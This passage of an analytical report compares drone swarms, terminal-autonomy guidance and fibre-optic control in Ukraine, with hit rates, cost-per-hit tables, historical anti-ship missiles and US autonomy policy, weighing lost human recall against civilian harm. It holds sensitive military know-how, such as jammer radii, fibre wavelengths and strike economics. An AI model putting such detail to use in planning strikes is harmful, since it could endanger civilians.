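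American tests have been smaller and more tightly specified. At Camp Blanding, one operator sent three armed drones against three separate targets, according to Auterion (2026), which makes the drones' software. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop whether the drones used AI. Auterion also reports that in a simulated attack during an army exercise, soldiers marked four light vehicles on a screen and the drones carried out the attack without further input. People therefore chose each vehicle, as they do with terminal autonomy. The software was less constrained in a June test in England, where swarms picked out targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026).

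Newsroom America reports in *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) that the Pentagon is also developing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, says it wants commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. An order to "stay clear of the village" would then have to become a boundary on a map, and the commander would need to check that boundary before the link fails.

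### Limits that hold when the drones lose contact

Critics argue that swarms are inherently unpredictable because small changes in what one drone does can alter the whole attack. Engineers reply that a commander doesn't need to know each drone's path to know what the group will do. For example, when the ten drones choose at random, nobody can say which vehicle a given drone will hit, but between two and five vehicles will survive in about 97 percent of attacks.

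A reliable prediction of how many vehicles will be hit is enough if the vehicles are interchangeable. But if one of them is parked beside a school, the commander needs to know whether that one will be hit.

Mathematical proofs can give firmer limits than statistics. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, proved that a certain kind of auction always ends without two drones claiming the same task. Under further conditions on how tasks are scored, the resulting plan is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. But the proof assumes that every drone can exchange messages with every other, directly or through other drones. If jamming splits the group, the guarantee applies only within each part.

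| Limit on the group | Does it survive a loss of contact between drones? |
|---|---|
| No more strikes than warheads launched | Yes |
| Every strike inside a set area | Yes, if each drone knows its own position |
| No target attacked twice | Only if the crew assigned targets before launch |
| At least half the value of the best plan | No |
| No more than three strikes in a village | Only if the crew gave permission to three particular drones before launch |

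A force that wants dependable limits under jamming must accept a less flexible swarm, as the village limit shows. Drones in contact can count their strikes and stop at three. If they split into two groups that can't communicate, each group may make three strikes, for a total of six. Permitting only three particular drones to strike there, once each, keeps the limit intact, but if two of them crash, the swarm can make only one strike there.

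None of these limits makes the individual strikes lawful. A swarm can stay inside its area, avoid duplication and still attack ten buses.

### Trials with the radios cut

Ten drones form 45 pairs. If each pair can be in or out of contact, there are about 35 trillion patterns of contact, so no army can test them all. Testers can sample patterns at random in simulation, including ones in which contact fails and returns halfway through an attack. They should also insert false detections and a drone that sends false information to the others.

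Simulated results need support from real flights, because a simulation may leave out the delay or interference that would make the group fail. One flight by ten drones counts as one trial of the group, not ten. By the rule of three, to show with 95 percent confidence that the group fails on no more than about 1 percent of flights, testers need 300 group flights without a failure, or 3,000 individual drone flights.

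The most informative trials would increase the size of the group in steps, from three drones to eight, 25 and then 100. Before each increase, the makers would forecast how many targets the group will hit, how many it will hit twice, and how often it will break its limits when testers cut the radios. If the forecasts stay accurate, the claim that swarms are inherently unpredictable is wrong for that design and those conditions. If 25 drones do things that eight never did and the makers did not foresee, tests with 25 give an army no good reason to launch 100.

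## Terminal autonomy compared with fibre-optic cable in Ukraine

A drone on a fibre-optic cable has no radio link for a jammer to cut, so its pilot can watch and steer until impact. If such drones hit as often as drones that finish the attack autonomously, an army could beat jamming and keep the ability to abort. Ukraine and Russia use both methods, but neither has published a fair comparison.

### How each method gets past a jammer

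A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre without the sheath that protects an internet cable. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the spool and a converter replace the radio. The converter turns the camera picture into light and sends it down the fibre, and the pilot's commands travel the other way at a different wavelength. The drone's electronics still give off faint radio noise, but according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, it is very hard to detect. *Fiber Optic Drones* adds that current countermeasures need physical access to the cable.

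Oleksii Babenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, says in UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* that most Ukrainian models send video at 1,550 nanometres and commands at 1,310, where attenuation (the loss of light along the fibre) is three times as high per kilometre. Over a length of fibre that halves the video light, the command light is halved three times, leaving an eighth. A pilot can therefore lose control while the picture is still good, and would be unable to steer away if a bus pulled up at the target. Russian drones avoid much of this problem by using 1,490 to 1,550 nanometres and a transmitter twice as strong.

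CSIS saw a demonstration of The Fourth Law's terminal autonomy module. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone. On a rival module, the VGI-9, the pilot can still make small corrections if the radio works. Before locking onto a target, the pilot can also set the drone to hold its height, speed and heading through a jammed area, in the hope that the link returns beyond it.

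Which method works better depends on where the jammers are. Some Russian jammers protect a single valuable object within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone that locks on from 1 km, the average recognition range CSIS gives for combat, is well outside that radius. Russia also has large jammers that cover much wider areas. A cable works against both types, but a radio drone may never get close enough to lock on in an area covered by a large jammer.

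### What the published hit rates are worth

Based on interviews, CSIS reports success rates of 10 to 20 percent for drones flown by hand and 70 to 80 percent for those with onboard guidance. The interviews also suggest that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent by hand. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a combat hit rate of around 80 percent for drones with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module.

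Babenko's figures for Ukrainian fibre-optic drones are much lower, at 10 to 30 percent at distances up to 15 km and up to 50 percent with 10 km spools. He says intercepted Russian communications suggest 80 percent for Russian units at up to 20 km. In an interview for *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the drone commander of Ukraine's Azov brigade gave a figure of about 50 percent for fibre-optic drones and said the figure for radio drones could fall to 30 percent.

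| Method | Hit rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, steered by hand | 10–20% | CSIS interviews with officers and makers |
| Radio, steered by hand | About 30% in bad conditions | One Ukrainian commander |
| Terminal autonomy | 70–80% | CSIS interviews |
| Ukrainian fibre, 10 km spool | Up to 50% | One maker; one commander |
| Ukrainian fibre, up to 15 km | 10–30% | One maker |
| Russian fibre, up to 20 km | 80% | Intercepts, relayed by a Ukrainian maker |

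These figures are estimates by officials, soldiers and makers, or readings of enemy radio traffic, and none comes from a controlled trial. They also don't all measure the same thing. The Azov commander's 50 percent figure applies only to drones in full working order, and he later described it as the chance of reaching the target, which is easier than damaging it. CSIS notes that crews using onboard guidance expect to hit within a "reasonable radius", not at a particular point on a tank.

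The most important question about a hit rate for terminal autonomy is whether it includes drones that never locked on. Suppose jamming stops 40 of 100 drones before they can lock on, and 80 percent of the other 60 hit. Then 48 of the 100 launches succeed, about the same rate as for drones with a good Ukrainian cable. Crews also tend to save cable for places where radio fails, so simple averages probably make fibre look worse than it is.

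Commercial interest is a problem here too, because Babenko criticises other firms' fibre while his company sells a competing drone with the TFL-1 module. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten test launches with TFL-1 all hit. This result is encouraging, but a module that hits 74 percent of the time would get ten hits from ten launches about one time in 20.

Some of the earlier evidence was much less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked poorly on front-line quadcopters, though it normally worked on fixed-wing drones. By then both armies had turned to fibre while they waited for the technology to mature. By July 2026, Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, thought that terminal guidance had largely solved the jamming problem. In The Gaze's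 *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot in the Kharkiv region who hit what looked like a tank from about 20 km away said he could not have done it without the guidance. These accounts suggest improvement since 2025, but they don't include a success rate.

The best battlefield evidence for fibre-optic drones comes from the Russian region of Kursk, where Ukrainian troops held ground until March 2025. The Atlantic Council credits Russian fibre-optic drones with helping to make that position unsustainable, and reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did. Terminal autonomy and fibre-optic control probably both work better than an ordinary radio link under heavy jamming, but the figures are too weak to show which of the two hits more often.

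### What a hit costs

Dividing the price of a drone by its hit rate gives the average cost of the drones needed for one hit. The Lupynis-10, a quadcopter with the TFL-1 module, sells for 20,500 hryvnias, or $480, on Ukraine's military marketplace. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the module adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost, so a similar drone without it would cost roughly $420. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias for Vyriy's version with the module.

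A fibre-optic drone with a 10 km range cost about $1,200 in May 2025, according to the Azov commander. Fibre was then a minor expense at $4 to $5 per kilometre. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports that Chinese suppliers raised the price to $20, and sometimes $30, in early 2026. The Financial Times still put the price at $30 in November, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru.

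The 2026 prices for fibre-optic drones in the table are estimates. They assume that everything except the fibre still costs $1,150 and that fibre costs $30 per kilometre.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, steered by hand | $420 | 10–20% | $2,100–4,200 |
| Terminal autonomy | $480 | 70–80% | $600–690 |
| Fibre, 10 km, 2025 price | $1,200 | 50% | $2,400 |
| Fibre, 10 km, 2026 price | $1,450 | 50% | $2,900 |
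| Fibre, 15 km, 2026 price | $1,600 | 10–30% | $5,300–16,000 |
| Fibre, 20 km, 2026 price, at the reported Russian hit rate | $1,750 | 80% | $2,200 |

Terminal autonomy would be cheaper per hit than any of these cables even if only a quarter of its launches succeeded, so this conclusion is much more certain than the hit rates behind it. The gap narrows at night, because a Lupynis with a thermal camera costs 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,120), according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. That is $1,400 per hit if 80 percent of launches succeed, although a cable drone would also need a thermal camera.

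A fibre-optic cable costs more than terminal autonomy, but it lets the operator abort a strike. At 10 km the difference is about $2,300 per hit. If a working link prevents one strike in 450 from hitting a scene that has changed, as estimated earlier, an army pays about $1 million for each mistaken strike it avoids. If scenes change ten times as often, it pays about $100,000. That is cheap if the mistake would have killed a family, but a brigade short of drones may consider only that the money for one hit by cable could have bought nearly five with terminal autonomy.

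Cost per hit also leaves out the danger to the crew, which grows with the number of launches each hit takes. A $2,000 price difference is trivial if the target is a tank.

### Range, weight, weather and broken cables

In January 2026 most Ukrainian units flew fibre-optic drones 15 to 25 km, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable* describes footage of a Ukrainian maker's drones hitting targets up to 50 km away. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports Russian ranges of 50 to 65 km. The Lupynis-10 can fly up to 30 km by radio. The Kolibri, a TAF Industries drone with the same guidance module, has a range of 40 km and can lock onto a vehicle from 1,000 metres, according to DroneXL (2026). Radio drones rarely reach such ranges under jamming. The Azov commander said in 2025 that state-supplied ones usually couldn't operate more than 5 to 8 km beyond the contact line.

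Neither method alone is suited to strikes at hundreds of kilometres. No one has demonstrated a cable that long, and a pilot cannot choose a target for terminal autonomy without a picture from the drone. Axe reports that Ukraine's newer fixed-wing drones with terminal guidance hit supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front, but one of these drones, the Hornet, uses a satellite terminal to do so. CSIS found that operators of the long-range Lyutyi drone steered the final approach largely by hand, in one case more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operators stayed in contact with the drones.

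A spool weighs more than a kilogram, which the drone could otherwise carry as explosives or a larger battery. The Lupynis-10, which has no spool, carries up to 4 kg. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes how Russian crews recover some of the lost payload by packing explosives into the spool's hollow core. Ukrainian engineers told him that the surrounding fibre dampens the fragments, so they were trying to put electronics there instead. A guidance module is a camera and a small circuit board, so it takes up much less of the drone's payload.

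Fibre-optic drones are slower, harder to fly and sensitive to extreme weather, according to UNITED24 Media. Fog hinders both fibre-optic control and terminal autonomy, because the pilot and the tracking software both depend on a view of the target. The pilot may do better with a poor view, because the software can lose an object that a person would recognise when it reappears.

The cable can also break. A kink or uneven winding on the spool can ruin a flight. Ukrainian makers mostly build their own winding machines, while Russia orders ready-wound spools from China. Other drones can also cut the cable by crossing it. Euromaidan Press (2025), in an account of a Ukrainian ground-robot unit, reports that most systems now have a backup radio for this reason. The radio helps little if the cable breaks where jamming is heavy.

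A fibre-optic cable lets the crew fly the drone without transmitting by radio, but it also leads back to them, and the think tank CEPA warns that it can reveal their location. Following one cable is probably difficult where hundreds of old ones cover the fields, and easier on a quiet stretch of front. A drone with terminal autonomy leaves no cable, but its pilot has to transmit for most of the flight.

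### Which of the four losses each method avoids

| Loss | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and abort | Kept until the last few seconds, if the cable holds | Lost between lock and impact when the radio fails |
| Deception | A dummy can still fool the pilot, who gets a closer look before impact | A dummy that fools the pilot at the lock has usually succeeded |
| Friendly fire | The crew can act on news until the last few seconds | The crew can act on news until the lock |
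| Unseen conditions | The pilot adapts; the cable can snag | The tracker can slip to another object |

A Lupynis drone flying at 80 km/h takes 23 to 45 seconds to cover the final 500 to 1,000 metres of its attack. If the radio fails when the drone locks onto its target, the operator cannot abort the attack during that time.

The pilot's closer view of the target may matter as much as the ability to react to a bus. In the earlier example, a tank is eight pixels long at 500 metres. At 100 metres it is nearly 40 pixels long, and a drone flying at 25 metres per second is still four seconds from impact. A pilot controlling the drone by cable may notice at that point that the target is a wooden decoy gun or a truck with a red cross on its side. When a drone with terminal autonomy is jammed, nobody sees these closer images.

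When a cable breaks, the drone usually crashes or misses. Makers could add a guidance module to a fibre-optic drone so that it continues the attack without supervision if the cable snaps after the lock. The pilot could still abort as long as the cable held. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. On a $1,200 drone, even a $100 module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 50 to a little over 54 percent.

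### What each side uses in 2026

In 2024 Ukraine made its first large purchase of AI-guided drones, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports an estimate by the CSIS study's author that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance. In September 2025 Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, predicted that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months. There is no reliable count of how many do. In May 2025 Russia began serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen.

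Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre vary widely. A Ukrainian analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that it was at most 15 percent along the whole front. StrategyPage later gave higher figures for both armies. A drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026) said that Russians used fibre for 90 percent of their attacks in his combat area. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the largest Ukrainian share.

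| Date | Drones counted | Share using fibre |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Azov brigade's drone battalion | Under 5% |
| January 2026 | All drones along the front | At most 15% |
| April 2026 | Ukrainian drones | 32% |
| April 2026 | Russian drones | 24% |
| May 2026 | Russian attack drones in one part of Kharkiv region | 90% |
| September 2026 | Ukrainian National Guard's drones | 70%, up from about 20% |

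These figures can all be roughly right, because units buy different drones and crews use more fibre where jamming is worst. Ukraine's total supply has grown. The military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through central contracts in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). That is at least 344,000 drones in under four months, or about 3,000 a day.

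Rising prices may now be limiting the use of fibre. DroneXL (2026) reported that in May the drone regiment analyst Dmytro Zhluktenko said a 50 km spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and crews were using fibre less than before. Drone makers compete with AI data centres for glass fibre. Data-centre demand grew by about 76 percent in 2025, and large Chinese producers have orders stretching into early 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reported a Ukrainian firm's complaint that prices had risen tenfold. Ukraine's defence ministry now lets contract prices follow the price of fibre, so the ministry bears the increase instead of the drone makers.

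Russia faces the same prices and has lost its domestic supply of optical fibre. Ukrainian drones hit its only plant, in Saransk, in spring 2025, and production had not resumed when Militarnyi reported on it in 2026. Militarnyi puts Russian consumption in 2025 at nearly 60 million km, about a tenth of world output. The maker of the Knyaz Vandal, a Russian fibre-optic drone, claims that Russia produces up to 50,000 such drones a month. Even if each carried a 50 km spool, a year's production at that rate would use only half of the 60 million km, so either Russia flies far more of these drones or much of the fibre is used for something else.

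Satellite links are becoming a third option. A Starlink terminal costs about 18,000 hryvnias ($420), while 35 km of fibre costs $700, not including winding. Babenko joked that a pilot with Starlink could fly the drone from a café in Kyiv. A satellite link restores the pilot's ability to abort at long range as long as the signal holds, and the Hornet adds terminal autonomy in case the signal drops.

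Russia's Molniya drone shows how freely an army can switch between methods. Russian crews have flown Molniyas through Starlink, and the Institute for the Study of War describes footage of Molniya-2s on fibre-optic cables. The Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no communication link. The airframe is much the same in each version, but the last decision a human makes differs greatly.

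Fibre is expensive, and jamming can start before a pilot has locked on to a target. Both problems push armies toward autonomous target selection, which needs neither a cable nor a pilot watching live video. By May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets without an operator's approval. That month Ukraine announced a mothership that can release two small attack drones up to 300 km away. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said the system could find and strike targets autonomously. The company The Fourth Law includes a stage called "search and destroy" in its published plan, but it expects operators to remain necessary for the next two to three years. With fibre-optic drones, crews have no technical reason to remove the operator.

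### Drawing lots at the launch site

Ukraine could compare terminal autonomy with fibre-optic cable without taking on new risks. After a crew had chosen a target within range of both types of drone, an officer would open a sealed envelope specifying which one to launch. This would stop crews from saving the cable drones for the hardest targets. A third group of envelopes could specify a cable drone with a guidance module.

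The testers would have to count every drone they assigned, including those that failed on the ground or never locked onto a target. They would need about 400 launches of each type to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 50 percent from one of 60 percent, far fewer than the number of fibre-optic drones Ukraine received each day in early 2026. They should compare the two types separately under jammers that protect single vehicles and jammers that cover a wide area, because terminal autonomy could outperform fibre-optic cable under one kind of jamming but not the other.

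A surveillance drone should film each strike, since a jammed drone with terminal autonomy cannot show what it hit. Reviewers could then judge the damage and look for bystanders without knowing which type of drone the crew launched. The testers should also record each time the pilot of a cable-guided drone turned it away in the last 45 seconds, and why. Dividing the extra cost of the cable by the share of flights that ended this way would give a measured cost per mistake avoided, which would replace the $1 million estimate.

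## What armed forces have chosen in practice

Armed forces have had to judge the value of recall without trials that measure it. The weapons they bought, restricted and withdrew over more than 40 years give some idea of how they make that judgment. This evidence is indirect, because a navy may retire a missile for reasons unrelated to recall.

### The missile the US Navy did not want to fire

The Tomahawk cruise missile is best known for hitting fixed targets on land, but the first version to enter service, in 1982, was the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the US Navy bought to sink Soviet warships far beyond the reach of a ship's own sensors. The technical history *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes how it worked. The crew fired the missile toward the target's expected position. Short of that position, the missile began weaving, searching for enemy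 radar signals and using its own radar to lock onto a ship. It then flew just above the waves and struck with a 450 kg warhead.

The missile had to search for its target because ships move. It flew at 880 km/h and had a range of 460 km, so a shot at full range took 31 minutes. A warship travelling at 30 knots covers 29 km in that time and could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres.

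The sighting was also out of date before launch. Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark* describes exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s in which reports from satellites and other distant sensors typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive. An extra 20 minutes widens the circle the target could be in to about 7,100 square kilometres. The reports also missed some of the other ships near the target.

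If there were one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, the smaller circle would hold about three and the larger one about seven. A missile that attacked the first ship it found would hit a merchant ship three times in four in the smaller circle and seven times in eight in the larger one. The TASM should have done better because it could detect Soviet radars, but it could not reliably tell warships from merchant ships.

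Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who trained on the TASM, explained the consequences in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Officers were not confident they knew how the scene would change between launch and arrival. The risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet fleet, but in anything less, a crew was unlikely to get approval to fire. McGrath called the TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also disliked wasting an expensive missile on a patch of sea that might be empty.

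The Navy never fired a TASM in combat and retired it in 1994. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute blames the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away. But according to Hess and Holland, a new satellite system in the late 1980s cut the reporting delay to seconds and showed neutral ships as well as hostile ones. By the time the whole fleet had receivers, far fewer Soviet warships were operating away from home waters, and the Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to attack land targets.

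The Navy therefore gave up the TASM, a missile its officers distrusted, when few targets remained for it. Its lack of combat use is weak evidence by itself, because the war it was meant for never happened. McGrath's account is better evidence, though it is one officer's recollection.

### A later missile that looks for one particular ship

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) also searches without a link, but for a ship that a person has chosen. It can fly up to 500 nautical miles (about 930 km). Scharre describes a simulation published by its maker, Lockheed Martin. A satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor fires two missiles at one of them, a cruiser. On the way, the missiles lose communications and GPS. They steer around air defences and detect five objects near the cruiser's expected position. They narrow these to three, then scan each until one matches the cruiser.

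If the simulation is accurate, the software has to rule out merchant ships in the area, which the TASM might have attacked. Even so, if the link fails halfway through a full-range flight at the TASM's speed, nobody can stop the missile for about half an hour. The simulation is also marketing material. After the New York Times raised concerns about the missile in 2014, Lockheed removed "autonomous" from its description, although the missile itself had presumably not changed.

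The Navy has since returned to the anti-ship Tomahawk, this time with a link. The version that entered service in 2004 has a satellite link that lets an operator redirect it in flight. A newer version adds a seeker for moving ships, and the Navy planned to put it on destroyers by late September 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). When Scharre asked McGrath what feature he would most like in a future weapon, McGrath chose a datalink over autonomy.

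The United States has long accepted the loss of recall when a weapon has little time to search. Homing missiles generally cannot be recalled after launch (Lipton, 2023, *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*). The American HARM missile, which homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon scatters 40 small warheads over several acres, and each has a few seconds to detect a vehicle beneath it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a missile designed to release six submunitions over a group of armoured vehicles that a person had selected, with each submunition picking its own vehicle.

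By contrast, the Pentagon cancelled two weapons meant to loiter and search, Tacit Rainbow for radars and LOCAAS for tanks, before either entered service. This may have reflected military culture rather than concern for bystanders. Scharre found strong cultural resistance in the American services to giving combat jobs to any uncrewed aircraft, including remotely piloted ones. The Navy, for example, changed its plans for a stealthy combat drone to a flying tanker.

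### Why the Harop has an operator and the Harpy does not

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes both the Harpy and the Harop. The Harpy can circle without an operator for two and a half hours, looking for radars to attack. For the later Harop, IAI replaced the radar-homing sensor with a camera and put an operator in control, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). In its Harop brochure (2025), IAI says the operator can abort the attack and advertises human control as a way of "avoiding collateral damage".

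The Harpy is still on sale, which suggests that IAI does not regret its autonomy. Palladyne AI's vendor listing, *HARPY*, advertises it as fully autonomous and says that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. Scharre names Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers. The smaller Mini Harpy carries both kinds of sensor, and IAI offers it with either an operator or full autonomy.

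The change of sensor explains the difference better. A weapon can find an air-defence radar by its signal, which few civilian objects send out. A camera shows trucks and buildings, which soldiers and civilians both use, so a camera-guided weapon has more need of someone to judge the picture. A Harpy still cannot detect an apartment block beside a radar. Its buyers probably accept this because the alternative is to send pilots within range of the missiles that the radar guides.

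### Ukraine's rule and Russia's practice

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would ban weapons with terminal autonomy, which Ukraine buys in large numbers. In practice, the rule appears to be that a person must decide on the strike, and software may then carry it out.

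Ukraine has gone beyond even this reading, if the accounts of the "Terminator mode" test near Bakhmut and the trials in Crimea are correct. Crimea is far from Ukrainian ground troops but has many more civilians than the Bakhmut front, and Kyiv regards them as its own citizens. The trials do not show whether Ukraine intends to drop the rule or only wants to know what it gives up by keeping it.

Russia has gone further. In April 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and was continuing to develop it there despite civilian casualties. It based this partly on Ukrainian examinations of captured V2Us, which had a computer able to run recognition software but no components for operator control. In a later paper with the same lead author, CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, though Russia has come closest. This is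 consistent with the earlier judgement because the later paper sets a higher standard, which includes planning the route and choosing how to strike.

On 3 July, the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniya drones in large numbers against Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, one of these drones killed three people. DSnews reports that Beskrestnov had told residents that drone detectors would no longer save them. Such detectors typically pick up radio signals, which these drones do not send.

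CSIS attributes Russia's progress to jamming and heavy losses rather than a breakthrough in AI. Russian crews also still fly fibre-optic drones, so Russia seems to use whichever drones can reach their targets.

### What the Pentagon is buying

American policy permits weapons that select their own targets if senior officials approve them under Directive 3000.09. American spending on autonomy is rising quickly. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much.

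On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together. Each service will also create its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November that sets a goal of starting initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise the command, though the memo says that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange".

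Despite the command's name, its mission does not commit the United States to weapons that choose their own targets, because "unmanned" also covers drones with pilots on the ground. The emphasis on cost may matter more. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) describes a shift from expensive conventional weapons to cheaper AI-driven ones. McGrath hesitated to fire the TASM partly because he had few missiles and might need them the next day. A modern missile can cost more than $1 million, about 2,000 times as much as a Lupynis drone. A commander with thousands of cheap drones would not need to save them, and would hold back only out of concern about what they might hit.

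The Pentagon could also buy drones with communication links and later stop depending on the links. Small Wars Journal points out that militaries buy weapons on the assumption that they will stay much the same, whereas a software update can greatly expand a drone's functions within a week. Units under pressure might therefore adopt full autonomy before anyone has formally approved it.

CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. It wants the United States to experiment now in its own exercises. Exercises would let American forces learn without endangering foreign civilians, but they cannot fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive the software.

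### The planner's comparison

Suppose a planner facing heavy jamming must choose between 100 ordinary radio-controlled drones and 100 that can finish an attack without a link. The inputs below are illustrative. Some come from earlier examples and the others are guesses.

In the short attack, a pilot locks the drone onto an isolated vehicle 20 seconds before impact. Of every 100 drones launched, 75 strike something if they operate without links, while 15 hit if they rely on radio. An event that should stop the attack occurs once every two hours on average. Diversion, friendly fire and recognition error each cause one mistaken strike per 1,000 launches.

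In the long search, the drone hunts near civilians for up to an hour and would need an hour on average to find a target. It passes 200 civilian vehicles and mistakes one in 1,000 for a military one. On average, a lasting change that would make any later attack wrongful occurs once every two hours. Diversion and friendly fire each spoil one launch in 100. Only five of 100 radio drones succeed, because most lose their link before the pilot finds anything.

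In both cases, the force loses one crew member per 1,000 launches. Drones without links save crew members because radio drones would need more launches to hit as many targets.

| Per 100 launches without a link | 20-second attack on an isolated vehicle | One-hour search near civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Added legitimate hits | 59.5 | 36 |
| Crew members saved | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mistaken strikes from missed aborts | 0.2 | 9 |
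| From diversion | 0.1 | 1 |
| From friendly fire | 0.1 | 1 |
| From recognition error | 0.1 | 18 |
| Added hits per mistaken strike | About 120 | About 1.2 |

The table is slightly unfair to drones without links, because it assumes that pilots with radio links make no mistakes.

For the short attack, the case for acting without a link holds even if the inputs are badly wrong. If all four kinds of mistake were ten times as common, the force would still gain about 11 hits for each mistaken strike. The conclusion changes only if the alternative works well. Compared with using a fibre-optic drone that hits half the time, the gain is about 50 hits per mistaken strike. If jamming is so light that radio drones also hit 75 times in 100, the force gains no hits and still makes the mistakes.

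The long search is much more sensitive to its inputs. The next table shows the added hits per mistaken strike when one input changes at a time. The original inputs gave 1.2.

| Input | One-tenth as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles passed, or the error rate per vehicle | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| Lasting changes per hour | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Friendly fire | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Diversion | 1.3 | 0.9 |

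The number of civilians along the route and how often the software mistakes them for targets therefore matter most. If the drone passes no civilian vehicles and lasting changes come only once in 20 hours, the force gains about 17 hits per mistaken strike, even though the search still lasts an hour. A Harpy hunting radars in an evacuated zone would be close to this case.

### Who bears the cost

Every mistaken strike counts equally in the totals, but commanders may weigh them differently. In the long search, about one of the 29 mistaken strikes is friendly fire. If the other 28 or so fall on the enemy's civilians, a commander who cares only about his own side gains 36 hits for each mistake he counts. If the same drones make the same number of hits and mistakes among his own country's civilians, he counts all 29 mistakes and gains only 1.2 hits for each.

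Russia and Ukraine have chosen differently under similar jamming, partly because most of the fighting takes place among Ukraine's own people. Similarly, the US Army restricted Patriot's firing decisions after the 2003 Iraq War, in which the system killed American and British aircrew.

The explanation also fits Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russian ports. Ukraine got the military benefit, while third countries bore much of the risk. Stray drones helped to bring down Latvia's government.

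The risk of harming outsiders also restrains a force if they can respond in ways that hurt it. The US Navy held back with the TASM even though many of the merchant ships at risk would have belonged to third countries. Sinking a neutral ship could have lost the United States an ally or widened a war. The same reasoning applies to Ukraine, which depends on foreign weapons and money and would suffer if a scandal threatened that support.

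The five countries that left the Ottawa mine treaty are a harder case, because any mines they lay would mainly endanger their own citizens. But a successful invasion would also harm those citizens, so these governments are weighing one danger to them against the other.

Who suffers the harm explains these choices better than the total amount of harm does. If armed forces considered only the total, Russia and Ukraine should both have kept searching drones away from inhabited cities. However, there are only a few cases, and some have other possible explanations. Russia may not regard civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia as a harm at all, since its drones repeatedly hit petrol stations there. Ukraine may be keeping its rule partly because its own searching drones do not yet work well enough.

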